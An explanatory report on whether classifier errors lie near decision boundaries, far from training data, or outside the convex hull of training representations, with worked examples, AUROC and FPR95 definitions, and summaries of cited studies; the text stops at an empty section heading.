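# Geometric signatures of failure in neural representation space

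## What are representations, decision boundaries and training regions?

A neural network turns every input into lists of numbers as it computes an answer. Each list can be treated as the coordinates of a point in space, so we can measure how close the point lies to the border between two answers, or how far it lies from the points that the training data produced. A geometric signature of failure is a pattern in those positions that tends to accompany wrong answers. If reliable signatures exist, a monitoring program could use them to warn people before they act on a bad output. That would be useful because a classifier returns an answer for every input, however strange. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) gives the example of a medical diagnosis model that stays highly confident on cases a doctor ought to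 check. Much of the research concerns image classifiers, which are also the easiest models to use for illustrating these ideas.

### From an image to a predicted class

A colour photograph of a cat, 224 pixels wide and 224 high, has three brightness values per pixel (red, green and blue), or 150,528 numbers in total. ResNet-18, a widely used image classifier, processes these numbers in layers. A layer computes many weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and applies a simple function to each sum, commonly one that replaces negative values with zero. The results are the layer's activations. Training adjusts the weights over many passes through labelled images until the network's answers mostly match the labels.

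ResNet-18 reduces the photograph to 512 activations at its penultimate layer, the last one before the class scores. These activations form the image's representation, or feature vector, written h(x) for an input x. Every layer has its own representation, but most geometric methods use this one.

The final layer gives each class k a raw score, the logit:

z_k = w_k · h(x) + b_k

That is, it multiplies each of the 512 activations by a weight belonging to class k, adds up the products and adds a constant. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities:

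p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Suppose there are three classes and the photograph gets logits of 4 for cat, 2 for dog and 0 for truck. The softmax gives 87%, 12% and 2% (rounded), so the predicted class is cat. The highest probability, 87%, is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), which many people use as a simple confidence score. Raising the cat logit from 4 to 5 increases the MSP from 87% to 95% because, as Hendrycks and Gimpel point out, the exponential function turns small additions to the logits into large changes in the probabilities.

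The probabilities also have to sum to one over the listed classes, which don't include "none of these". Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, imagine giving a cat-and-dog classifier a picture of an aeroplane. If the aeroplane has a feature that separates cats from dogs, the classifier may label it a cat or a dog with high confidence, although it looks like neither.

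### Why 512 numbers make a point

Two numbers give a position on a map, three give a position in a room, and 512 activations give a position in a 512-dimensional space. Distance is calculated the same way in each case. The ordinary distance between two representations is the square root of the summed squared differences between their activations, so it is zero only when all 512 activations match.

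Points separated by only a small distance of this kind must get similar logits. Each logit is a weighted sum of activations, so the gap in z_k between two points is at most the distance between them times the length of the weight vector w_k. Distance between raw pixels is a poorer guide to what a picture shows. Shifting a photograph of a striped shirt sideways by one pixel changes many pixel values, though a viewer would notice nothing. Researchers therefore often use feature distance as a stand-in for visual similarity. For instance, *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) measures how much a test image resembles ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, by its distance to the closest ImageNet photograph in another network's feature space.

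How much a logit changes when a point moves depends on the direction as well as the distance. The cat logit rises if the point moves in the direction of the cat weights, falls if it moves against them, and stays the same if it moves at right angles to them. In a ten-class problem, the logits depend on at most ten of the 512 independent directions, so a point can move any distance along the other 502 without changing any class score. A representation can therefore lie extremely far from everything in the training set while the network's answer and confidence stay the same.

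There is also no single correct distance. An activation that ranges from 0 to 100 outweighs one that ranges from 0 to 1, so some methods use the squared Mahalanobis distance, D², which rescales each direction by how much the data vary along it. All of these distances are specific to one layer of one network. If the network is trained again from a different random start, the same photograph maps to a different point.

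A decision boundary is the set of points where two classes tie for the top score. Each boundary is made of flat pieces in the penultimate layer's space, because the class scores are weighted sums of that layer's activations and the difference between two weighted sums is also a weighted sum. The same boundary can have a complicated shape in pixel space. A point's margin is its distance to the nearest boundary. "Training region" is a looser term for the part of the space that the training data occupy, and people define its edge in more than one way.

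### Three hypotheses about where errors lie

The boundary hypothesis is that errors lie near decision boundaries. Close to a boundary, a slight change in the features can flip the answer, and examples of the two classes are most likely to be mixed.

The hull hypothesis is that errors lie outside the convex hull of the training representations. The convex hull of a set of points is the set of all their weighted averages, with non-negative weights that sum to one; in two dimensions, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. With training points at (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4), the point (1, 1) is inside the hull because it is half the first plus a quarter of each of the others. The point (3, 3) is outside because it would need weights of three quarters on both (4, 0) and (0, 4), which sum to more than one. The rationale is that a prediction inside the hull blends known cases,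 while outside it the data no longer constrain the answer from all sides.

The distance hypothesis is that errors lie far from the training representations, because training never corrected the network's answers there.

All three concern how often errors occur, so none requires the network to be wrong at every point in the suspect area. They are easy to confuse because each amounts to "the network fails on odd inputs", but a two-dimensional picture is enough to show that they differ on particular points.

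A hypothetical network has only two features and two classes, cats and dogs. Its decision boundary is the vertical line x = 0, with cats to the left and dogs to the right. The training cats fill two square patches from x = −10 to x = 0, one between heights 0 and 10 and the other between heights 30 and 40. The training dogs fill the mirror-image patches on the right. The convex hull of the training data is the rectangle from x = −10 to x = 10 and from height 0 to height 40, which includes the empty band between heights 10 and 30. The gap between the two logits is 0.3 times the distance from the boundary. Four new inputs all fall on the cat side.

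| Input | Position | Distance to boundary | Convex hull | Distance to nearest training patch | Probability of "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (−0.1, 5) | 0.1 | inside | 0 | 51% |
| B | (−10.2, 5) | 10.2 | outside | 0.2 | 96% |
| C | (−9, 20) | 9 | inside | 10 | 94% |
| D | (−30, 5) | 30 | outside | 20 | 99.99% |

Only the boundary hypothesis marks A as suspect. Only the hull hypothesis marks B, which is just outside the hull but close to training cats. Only the distance hypothesis marks C, which is inside the hull but in the empty band. The hull and distance hypotheses both mark D. The classifier is most confident at D because its probabilities in this picture depend only on the distance to the boundary.

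In *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects*, Becktor, Schöller and colleagues (2023) draw a similar picture with five clusters and use the standard terms for the two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from variability in the data and appears between the clusters, while epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge and appears in regions without data.

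The hull hypothesis uses the word "interpolation", which has two meanings in machine learning. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, define interpolation as prediction for a point inside the convex hull of the data or on its edge, and extrapolation as prediction for a point outside. Elsewhere, to interpolate means to fit the training examples exactly, with zero training error. *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (2018) uses this second meaning, and it is still current. Zhao (2026), for example, refers to "interpolating models" in this sense in *From Approximation to Emergence*. Whether a new point lies in the hull doesn't depend on the model, so a network with zero training error can be tested on an image outside the hull, and a straight-line fit that misses every training example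 can be tested on one inside it. Here "interpolation" refers to the hull unless the text says otherwise.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

An input is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the distribution that produced the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it does not. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used set of tests, gives a more formal definition, in which a distribution is OOD when nearly all of its probability falls in a region where the training distribution has almost none. Its example is a picture of a car given to a classifier of animals. The definition depends only on where an input comes from, so the representation of an OOD image may well fall in the middle of a training cluster.

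Distributions can shift in two main ways. Semantic shift introduces classes the model never learned. Covariate shift changes the input's appearance but not its correct label. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) gives examples for a driving system. A bicycle is a semantic shift if the training data had no bicycles, and night-time is a covariate shift if the training data was collected in daylight.

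Most work on OOD detection looks only for new classes, according to the survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021). By that convention, a blurry photo of a dog still counts as in-distribution, although blurry photos may not come from the training distribution at all. *COOkeD* (2025) explains that a classifier should be able to handle such images, so a detector should let them through. The survey allows exceptions for high-risk uses such as medical imaging, where it may be better to reject anything unlike the training data.

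The distinction between the two shifts is not always clear either. Suppose a classifier trained only on the classes "dog" and "vehicle" is shown a cat. A cat is a new class, so this looks like semantic shift. But Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky observe that if the network actually learned to tell animals from vehicles, the cat is just another animal and the shift looks covariate.

Researchers also sort OOD inputs into near and far. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, give the example of a classifier of apes and bears, for which a meerkat is near OOD and a photograph of a house number is far OOD. In *OpenOOD* (2022), the predecessor of OpenOOD v1.5, near-OOD collections differ from the training data only in their classes, while far-OOD collections also have an obviously different style. Neither term refers to a measured distance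 in feature space. For ImageNet, with its thousand varied classes, Zhang and colleagues could not sort the test collections by meaning, so they sorted them by how hard existing detectors found them. "Far" therefore partly means "easy to detect" in that benchmark, and a detector's better score on far OOD is not independent evidence that it responds to distance.

OOD detection, then, asks whether an input comes from somewhere else. Failure detection asks whether the model's answer is wrong. With the apes and bears:

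- An ordinary photograph of an ape that the model labels "bear" is a failure, but it is not OOD.
- A blurred ape that the model labels "ape" is no failure, whichever side of the ID line one puts it on.
- A meerkat is both OOD and a failure, since every label available to the model is wrong.

The two tasks therefore coincide only on new classes. Jaeger and colleagues object that the standard OOD tests reward a score for passing the mislabelled ape as normal, even though most of the papers using those tests say their purpose is to catch classifier failures. One remedy is to use two scores. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) accepts a prediction only if the input looks familiar enough on one score and the label looks trustworthy enough on the other. It counts the acceptance as a success only if the input is ID and the label is right.

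### AUROC and FPR95

To test these ideas, researchers need to measure how well a score separates two groups. Two measures recur throughout this report, and a small counting example shows how both work.

This example has 20 ID images, 10 OOD images, and a score that should be higher for familiar inputs. One ID image scores 31, and the other 19 score 41, 42, 43 and so on up to 59. Of the OOD images, six score below 31, one scores 35, and the other three score 45.5, 50.5 and 55.5.

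AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one, with ties counting half. Here the ID images are the positives, and there are 20 × 10 = 200 possible pairs. The six lowest-scoring OOD images score below all 20 ID images, which makes 120 correctly ordered pairs. The OOD image at 35 scores below 19 ID images, and the last three score below 14, 9 and 4. The total is 166 correctly ordered pairs out of 200, an AUROC of 0.83. Guessing would give 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1. The calculation is the same for failure detection, with right answers as the positives and wrong answers as the negatives.

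FPR95 is the false positive rate at the threshold that gives a 95% true positive rate, and lower values are better. Accepting 95% of the ID images, or 19 of the 20, requires a threshold of 41. Three of the ten OOD images also score above 41, so FPR95 is 30%.

In this literature, a "positive" is usually an ordinary input, so a false positive is an OOD input that the detector accepted as ordinary, and FPR95 counts these missed OOD inputs. *In or Out?* (2023) and *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) both define it that way. The term can be confusing at first because in medicine a "positive" is usually the abnormal case and a false positive is a false alarm.

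In OpenOOD v1.5, a prominent exception, Zhang and colleagues treat the OOD inputs as positive. In the example, catching 95% of ten OOD images means catching all ten, so the threshold must rise above 55.5, and 16 of the 20 ID images fall below it. The same scores now give an FPR95 of 80%. The AUROC is still 0.83, because swapping the groups and reversing the score leaves every pair in the same order. Becktor and colleagues found papers that cite one another but use opposite conventions, with no notice of the difference, so an FPR95 figure means little unless the reader knows which group was positive.

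Neither number reflects how rare OOD inputs are in practice. Suppose the detector with the 30% FPR95 is run on 10,000 inputs, of which 10 are OOD. It rejects about 7 of those 10, but it also rejects about 500 ordinary inputs.

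## Do errors lie close to decision boundaries?

The boundary hypothesis is easy to test at the penultimate layer, where a short formula gives the exact distance from a representation to the nearest decision boundary. Wrong answers tend to lie closer to a boundary than right ones, but there are large exceptions, and a network can be wrong far from any boundary. If we measure distance in pixels instead, almost every image is very close to a boundary, including the images that the network gets right.

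### The margin formula

Suppose class i has the highest logit for some input. Its boundary with another class j lies on the flat surface

(w_i − w_j) · h + (b_i − b_j) = 0

The vector w_i − w_j is at right angles to this surface. If the representation moves a distance t straight towards the surface, the logit gap z_i − z_j shrinks by t times the length of w_i − w_j, and no other direction shrinks it faster. The gap therefore reaches zero after a distance of

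d_ij = (z_i − z_j) / ‖w_i − w_j‖

where the double bars mean length. The margin is the smallest of these distances over all the classes other than i.

A classifier with two features and two classes might have weight vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) and no added constants. An input with features (2, 1.5) then gets logits of 2 and 1.5, a gap of 0.5. The difference between the weight vectors, (1, −1), has length √2, or about 1.41. The margin is therefore 0.5 / 1.41 ≈ 0.35, and the softmax gives the top class a probability of 62%.

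Many papers use the logit gap between the top two classes without dividing it by the length of the difference between their weight vectors. Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024) note in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* that this gap is proportional to the true margin if every pair of weight vectors is equally far apart. Otherwise, the runner-up class may not have the nearest boundary. For example, if the runner-up trails the top class by 1 with a weight difference of length 1, and the third class trails by 1.2 with a weight difference of length 2, the distances are 1 and 0.6, so the third class's boundary is closer.

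Liu and Qin (2023) prove in *Fast Decision Boundary based Out-of-Distribution Detector* that the formula gives the exact distance to the nearest boundary. For the other classes, it gives only a lower bound on the distance, because a third class may outscore both i and j where they tie.

### From margin to confidence

With two classes, the margin d fixes the confidence completely:

MSP = 1 / (1 + exp(−d‖w_1 − w_2‖))

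The two scores then rank all inputs in the same order. With more classes the rankings can differ, because the MSP depends on the gap to every other class and the margin depends only on the nearest boundary. In a thousand-class problem, if the top logit leads the runner-up by 2, the MSP can be anywhere from 0.7% to 88%, depending on how many other classes are close behind.

*How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (2026) gives an example with two images, one with class probabilities of 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01 and the other with 0.55, 0.23 and 0.22. The first has the higher MSP, but the second has the larger difference between its top two probabilities, 0.32 against 0.21. The logit gap is the logarithm of the ratio between the top two probabilities, so it is about 0.43 for the first image and 0.87 for the second. If the weight vectors are equally spaced, the image with the lower MSP is about twice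 as far from the boundary.

Rescaling the logits can also change which image has the higher MSP. Doubling every logit doubles both gaps, so the predicted classes and the order of the gaps stay the same. But the MSPs of the two images become 70% and 75%, which reverses their order. Liang, Peng and Sun (2024), in *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts*, identify this sensitivity to scale as a weakness of softmax scores and build their own scores from margins between raw logits. When *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* compared the MSP, the top-two probability gap and entropy (a measure of how evenly the probability is spread), each score came first in at least one test.

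### Why many errors lie near a boundary

One reason is that classes overlap. Suppose 60% of the inputs with a certain representation are cats and 40% are dogs. The best available answer, "cat", will be wrong 40% of the time. The ideal two-class boundary runs through the places where the classes are equally likely, so even an ideal classifier is wrong half the time there. Further away, one class dominates and errors become rarer. If a classifier's probabilities are accurate, an input classified with 62% confidence, like the one in the worked example, has a 38% chance of being misclassified.

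Imperfect learning also puts errors near boundaries. *A Boundary-Layer Mechanism for One-Third Scaling in Online Softmax Classification* (2026) analyses a simple model in which a network's logits are the correct ones plus small random noise of typical size σ. The noise can overturn the top class's lead only when that lead is about σ or smaller, so the error rate is roughly proportional to σ. Nearly all of the errors swap the first and second classes, because errors in which a third class overtakes the winner shrink at least as fast as σ².

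Small experiments fit this account. *Ductility Design Rules for Tungsten based Refractory High Entropy Alloys* (2026) uses a support vector machine, an older kind of model that learns a boundary directly. The misclassified alloys had a median distance of 0.745 from the boundary, compared with 1.233 for the correctly classified ones. A difference that large would occur by chance about twice in 10,000 tries.

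Hendrycks and Gimpel set the historical baseline for neural networks by using the maximum softmax probability (MSP) to separate right answers from wrong ones. Their image tests used MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (tiny colour photographs in 10 and 100 classes).

| Test collection | Error rate | AUROC of MSP for detecting errors | Mean confidence in wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
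| MNIST | 1.7% | 0.97 | 86% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.0% | 0.93 | 80% |
| CIFAR-100 | 20.7% | 0.87 | 66% |

On CIFAR-10, the average wrong answer had a confidence of 80%, but the MSP still ranked answers well because right answers usually had even higher confidence. Errors are closer to the boundary than right answers, which is enough for ranking, but 80% confidence doesn't mean an 80% chance of being right. The MSP also ranked answers well on text, with an AUROC of 0.82 when the task was judging whether film reviews were positive and 0.96 when it was labelling parts of speech in newspaper articles.

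The MSP remains hard to beat on ordinary test images. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, tested an alternative that applies six mild changes to an image, such as a small rotation or a blur, and treats the model's answer as less reliable if it varies. Over 201 evaluations, this consistency score was on average worse than the MSP at detecting errors in every family of models. For convolutional networks with frozen weights, its AUROC was 0.057 lower and it required 8 to 15 times as much computation.

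They explain this by proving that a change can flip the label only if the original logit gap is at most √2 times the distance the logits move. A flip is therefore mostly evidence of a small gap, which can be measured from the original output. Among images with similar gaps, the distance the logits moved predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.515, barely better than guessing.

### Margins of a whole network

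Margins also help to predict a network's generalisation gap, which is the difference between its accuracy on training data and on test data. In *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions*, Jiang, Krishnan and colleagues (2018) estimated this gap from the margins of correctly classified training points. They measured approximate margins at the input and at three hidden layers, and summarised each layer's distribution with five statistics, such as the median and quartiles. They then fitted a linear formula to predict the gap from the logarithms of the resulting 20 numbers.

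Jiang and colleagues first divided the raw distances at each layer by the overall spread of that layer's representations, because rescaling the weights can change these distances without changing the network's answers. For example, in a ReLU network, whose layers replace negative values with zero, multiplying one layer's weights by ten and dividing the next layer's by ten makes distances at the first layer's output ten times as large.

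The formula accounted for most of the variation in the generalisation gap. Its adjusted R² (where 1 is a perfect fit) was 0.94 for 216 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, 0.87 for 216 residual networks on the same images and 0.97 for 324 residual networks on CIFAR-100. On networks left out of the fit, R² was still between 0.81 and 0.96. One layer was not always enough, since the best single layer gave an adjusted R² of only 0.44 for the residual networks on CIFAR-10.

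*Distribution of Classification Margins* (2021) found a similar relationship across 100 convolutional networks. The area under the curve of sorted training margins predicted which networks would do better on test data. Results like these support a link between margins and errors at the level of whole networks. A network with generally small margins will probably make more mistakes, but its margin distribution doesn't identify which inputs it will get wrong.

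### Large margins far from the data

Multiplying the features in the worked example by ten moves the point from (2, 1.5) to (20, 15). The logits become 20 and 15, the margin grows from 0.35 to 3.5, and the confidence rises from 62% to 99.3%. If the training representations are about as large as the original point, the new point is far from all of them. But it is also further from the boundary, so a monitor that uses the margin or the MSP would rate its prediction as more reliable.

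Multiplying almost any input x to a ReLU network by an ever larger factor α makes the softmax probability of some class approach 100%. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved this in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*.

The proof relies on ReLU networks being piecewise affine. Such a network divides the input space into a finite number of regions, and within each region every logit is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. As α grows, the point αx eventually enters a region that extends to infinity and never leaves it. If the weights for class k in that region are v_k and the constant is a_k, the gap between classes k and j is

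α(v_k − v_j) · x + (a_k − a_j)

The first term grows in proportion to α, so one class pulls further and further ahead. The softmax depends only on these gaps, and its top probability approaches one. (The same linearity governs how ReLU networks extrapolate when they predict a quantity.)

The theorem applies to networks that use ReLU or a similar piecewise linear function, including those with convolutions, residual connections and the usual kinds of pooling. Within each region, no two classes may have identical weights, which Hein and colleagues consider a very weak requirement. The inputs must also be able to grow without limit, so the theorem does not apply directly to images, whose pixel values have a maximum. It also doesn't establish how far from the data a point must be before the confidence gets high.

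Some classifiers do not become more confident as inputs move away from the training data. Hein and colleagues contrast ReLU networks with radial basis function networks, whose logits are sums of terms that shrink with distance from the training points. Far from all the data, the logits approach zero, so every class gets about the same probability.

Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to their digit classifier and got a mean confidence of 91%. The MSP still separated noise from digits with an AUROC of 0.90, because the digits usually scored even higher. *Noise reduction in BERT NER models for clinical entity extraction* (2026) describes an explanation that Pearce and colleagues offered in 2021. Unfamiliar inputs tend to lack the features that a network has learned to detect, so they produce weaker activations. In the worked example, this corresponds to dividing the features by ten instead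 of multiplying them, which moves the point towards the boundary. On this view, overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs in the final layer causes more trouble than very high confidence far from the boundary.

Liu and Qin measured boundary distances in several networks and found the same tendency. Representations of ID images were usually further from the boundaries than those of OOD images. In both groups, distances also grew as representations moved away from the mean of the training features, so an OOD image far from that mean could be as far from the boundaries as an ordinary ID image. To correct for this, their detector, fDBD (fast Decision Boundary based Detector), averages the distances to the boundaries with all the other classes and divides by the distance from the training mean.

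In the worked example, with the training mean at (0, 0), the division gives both points the same score, since 0.35 / 2.5 and 3.5 / 25 both equal 0.14. The remote point no longer looks safer than the original, but it doesn't look more suspicious either.

On a CIFAR-10 classifier tested with four OOD datasets, fDBD reduced the average FPR95 from 61% for the MSP to 31%. On ImageNet, the average fell from 67% to 51%. Dividing by the distance from the training mean raised the AUROC by 1.2 to 5.3 points in all four ImageNet comparisons, although that distance was nearly useless as a score on its own. These are good results for OOD detection, but they don't show that fDBD finds the ID images that a classifier misclassifies.

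### A boundary next to almost every image

Margins in pixel space behave quite differently. The input-space margin is the size of the smallest change to the image that alters the predicted class. For a deep network, it has no simple formula and is intractable to compute exactly, so researchers estimate it by searching for small changes that alter the prediction.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered very slightly, often invisibly, to make a network change its answer. Adversarial examples exist because a small change to every pixel can add up. For a small enough change, the logit gap behaves like a weighted sum of the pixel values. A 224-by-224 colour photograph has 150,528 of these values. If the weights have an average size of 0.01, changing every value by 0.001 in the harmful direction moves the gap by about 1.5. Random noise of the same size would mostly cancel out,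 which is why people rarely find these changes by accident.

In a network without special protection, a change too small to see can push practically any image across a decision boundary. Ngnawé and colleagues point out that input-space margins may mean little for such models, because all of their inputs lie close to a boundary. A detector that flagged every input this close to a boundary would flag correct predictions as well as errors.

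Errors can still lie closer to the boundary than correct predictions do. In *RAT*, Yan and Weng (2025) measured how much an image had to change to flip its label, where the size of a change is the largest change in any single pixel value. For an ordinary ResNet-18, the median was 0.00017 for misclassified images, about a fifth of the 0.00089 for correctly classified ones. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, both medians are far below 0.0039, the smallest change that a standard 8-bit image file can store.

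Networks can learn to resist these attacks through adversarial training, in which they train on altered images with the correct labels. In Yan and Weng's experiment, this raised the medians to 0.0033 and 0.00049. Error detection did not improve (AUROC was 0.829 before the training and 0.825 after) because right and wrong answers had both moved away from the boundary. Yan and Weng then designed a training method that pushes correctly classified examples away from the boundary and pulls misclassified ones towards it. On CIFAR-10, the pixel-space margin of one network trained this way detected errors better than its MSP did, with an AUROC of 0.959 against 0.937. On ImageNet, the margin did worse than MSP, with 0.847 against 0.868.

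Feature-space and input-space margins can disagree, because the layers in between can turn small pixel changes into large changes in the representation. They agree much better after adversarial training. Ngnawé and colleagues ranked images by each margin in many adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. In most networks, the two rankings were strongly correlated, with a rank correlation of up to 0.86, where 1 means an identical order. In those networks, the logit gap, which takes little compute, can identify images whose predicted label an attacker could easily change. Two networks had a much weaker correlation, and the logit gap was worse at identifying such images. An image whose predicted label is easy to change may still be classified correctly.

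After an attack succeeds, the margin can be misleading. Kalita and Singh attacked images by changing each pixel value by up to 2/255, then tried to tell attacked images from clean ones. The MSP had an AUROC of 0.37, which is below 0.5 because the attacked images usually had higher confidence than the clean ones. The attack had therefore moved them well past the boundary. The consistency score had an AUROC of 0.83, although it had done worse than the MSP on ordinary errors. An attacker who knows about the consistency score can evade it, but then succeeds much less often.

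### Ambiguous inputs and confident errors

Some errors near a boundary are unavoidable. If a photograph is so blurred that it could equally be a cat or a dog, more training won't reveal which, and the sensible response to a small margin is to abstain or ask a person. *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) cites earlier papers that warn against inferring more than this kind of ambiguity from softmax outputs. In one of them, van Amersfoort and colleagues (2020) argue that the softmax reliably captures only aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from ambiguity or noise in the data itself.

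Confident errors lie well inside the wrong class's region, so looking for small margins will not detect them. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) reports both uncertain and confident errors in the same retinal images, from networks that mark blood vessels pixel by pixel. The most common errors were at the edges of vessels, where the correct label is hard to determine, and uncertainty rose there. The networks also mistook bright reflections for vessels with high confidence, and neither of the two uncertainty methods it tested caught those errors reliably. The paper describes them as the most dangerous errors for clinical use.

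Confident errors can make up a large share of a classifier's mistakes. *Confidence Driven Classification of Application Types* (2025) tested two classifiers that identify which kind of application produced a stream of network traffic. Around 60% of one classifier's errors and 40% of the other's had a maximum softmax probability (MSP) above 0.9.

Correct predictions can even tend to get higher uncertainty scores than errors. *SECURE-AI* (2026) describes a cough detector that estimated its uncertainty by running the network repeatedly with random activations switched off. On one collection of recordings, discarding the most uncertain half lowered the accuracy from 78.2% to 60.4%, so the discarded half must have been about 96% correct. This is only one system and one way to estimate uncertainty, but it is a good reason to test a confidence score on the kind of data people will use it on.

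One cause of confident errors is a difference in class proportions between the training and test data. Kalita and Singh found many "stable but wrong" predictions on OCTMNIST, a collection of retinal scans. These were wrong answers that stayed the same under all the mild changes to the image. OCTMNIST's training and test sets have different class proportions, and a classifier's probabilities are skewed towards the classes that were common in training. Correcting for this removed about 40% of the gap between the model's accuracy and its consistency.

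In *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, Shin and Kim (2026) explain geometrically why the maximum softmax probability (MSP) can miss errors. Because the MSP is a single number, to a first approximation it changes in only one direction around any given representation. In a network with 768 features, a representation can therefore shift slightly in the other 767 directions with almost no effect on the MSP. A confident error could differ from the correct answers along any of those directions and still have nearly the same MSP.

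Most geometric scores repeat information already in the MSP. For example, Shin and Kim found that measuring an image's distance to its predicted class, instead of to the whole training set, raised the AUROC for detecting errors by 5.6 points when they used the distance score alone. When they combined the score with the MSP, the advantage fell to about 0.2 points. They conclude that fDBD, too, adds to the MSP only through the part of its score that has little to do with separating the classes.

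The part of the representation left over after they removed its main directions of variation did add information. An image was more suspect if this remainder looked unusual for its predicted class. The improvement was small where the MSP already worked well. In two versions of the same network, adding the new score raised the AUROC by 0.42 points where the MSP was weaker and by 0.08 points where it was stronger. The gains were largest on natural shifts, such as ordinary objects photographed from odd angles or drawings of familiar things.

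## Do new inputs fall inside the convex hull of the training data?

New inputs almost never fall inside the convex hull of the training data once the data have more than a few dozen dimensions. Every test image in CIFAR-10 lies outside the hull of the 50,000 training images, both in pixel space and in the features of a trained network. Even ordinary images fall outside, because the hull of 50,000 points fills a negligible part of a high-dimensional space. This is a problem for the hull hypothesis, since a monitor that flagged every input outside the hull would flag right answers along with wrong ones.

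### The membership test

To find out whether a point x is in the hull of the training points x_1, …, x_N, a program looks for weights α_1, …, α_N such that

α_1x_1 + … + α_Nx_N = x, with every α_i ≥ 0 and α_1 + … + α_N = 1

Any such weights prove that x is inside. If there are none, some hyperplane (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three) has x on one side and all the training points on the other. Exactly one of the two always exists, so either answer comes with a proof that is easy to check. Both searches are linear programs, which ordinary software can solve.

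In the earlier example, the point (3, 3) was outside the hull of the training points (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4). The line x + y = 5 separates it from them, because its coordinates sum to 6 and those of each training point sum to at most 4.

The distance from x to the hull takes a little more work. It is the square root of the smallest value of

‖x − (α_1x_1 + … + α_Nx_N)‖²

over all weights that meet the same two conditions. This is a least-squares problem with constraints. For (3, 3), the best weights are one half on (4, 0) and one half on (0, 4), which gives (2, 2) as the nearest point of the hull and a distance of √2, or about 1.41.

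For CIFAR-10, there are 50,000 weights to find, and each image has 3,072 pixel values. *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (Yousefzadeh, 2021) speeds up the search by solving the problem for one piece of the training set, then adding the next piece and continuing from the previous solution. Most of the weights turn out to be zero. For one test image, the nearest point of the hull was a blend of only 26 training images. In 1976, Wolfe published a method for finding the nearest point in a polytope (a flat-sided shape such as a hull), and researchers are still working on faster methods, as in *Spherical Convex Hull Membership* (2026).

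### From a line to a ball

In one dimension, new points nearly always fall inside. Suppose we have N training values on a line and draw one more from the same continuous distribution. The new value is outside the hull only if it is the smallest or the largest of all N + 1 values. Each value is equally likely to hold either place, so the chance of being outside is 2/(N + 1) and the chance of being inside is

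(N − 1)/(N + 1)

That is 80% with 9 training values and 99.996% with 50,000.

In two or more dimensions, a point can be within the training range on every coordinate but outside the hull, as (3, 3) is. Nearly all new points in a high-dimensional ball are like this. *A geometric inequality and the complexity of computing volume* (Elekes, 1986) proved that the hull of any N points in a d-dimensional ball fills at most N/2^d of the ball's volume.

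The proof is short. Put the centre of the ball at 0, give the ball a radius of 1 and call the training points p_1, …, p_N. For each training point, draw a smaller ball whose diameter runs from the centre to p_i. A point q is in this smaller ball exactly when

q · q ≤ q · p_i

which is the d-dimensional version of the school theorem about angles in a semicircle. Now suppose that q is in the hull, so that q = α_1p_1 + … + α_Np_N. Taking the dot product of both sides with q gives

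q · q = α_1(q · p_1) + … + α_N(q · p_N)

The right-hand side is a weighted average of the numbers q · p_i. An average can't be larger than every number in it, so at least one q · p_i is at least as large as q · q, and q is in the corresponding small ball. The small balls therefore cover the whole hull. Each has a radius of at most 1/2, and halving the radius of a d-dimensional ball divides its volume by 2^d, so together the N small balls have at most N/2^d of the volume of the big one.

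A new point drawn uniformly from the ball therefore falls inside the hull with probability at most N/2^d. For 50,000 training points, this is 4.8% in 20 dimensions and 0.005% in 30. The limit holds wherever the training points lie in the ball, even if someone arranges them to make the hull as large as possible.

If the training points are also random draws from the ball, the result for a line applies to each coordinate. In 30 dimensions, the chance that the new point falls outside the training range on at least one coordinate is at most 30 × 2/50,001, or 0.12%. So more than 99.8% of new points are within the training range on every coordinate, but at most 0.005% are inside the hull.

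The true number of points needed to fill the ball is much larger than Elekes's inequality requires. Bonnet, Kabluchko and Turchi (2019), in *Phase transition for the volume of high-dimensional random polytopes*, showed that the hull of about (d/2x)^(d/2) random points fills a share e^(−x) of the ball when d is large. Filling half of it takes about (d/1.4)^(d/2) points. In 100 dimensions, that is roughly 10^93 points, compared with the 6 × 10^29 or so that the N/2^d limit alone would require. (The formula is exact only in the limit, so it is a rough guide for any particular d.)

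*A note on volume thresholds for random polytopes* (2020) shows that the required number of points grows at least exponentially with the dimension for a broad family of distributions on convex shapes, including the uniform distribution on any convex shape, not just the ball.

### The centre of a Gaussian cloud

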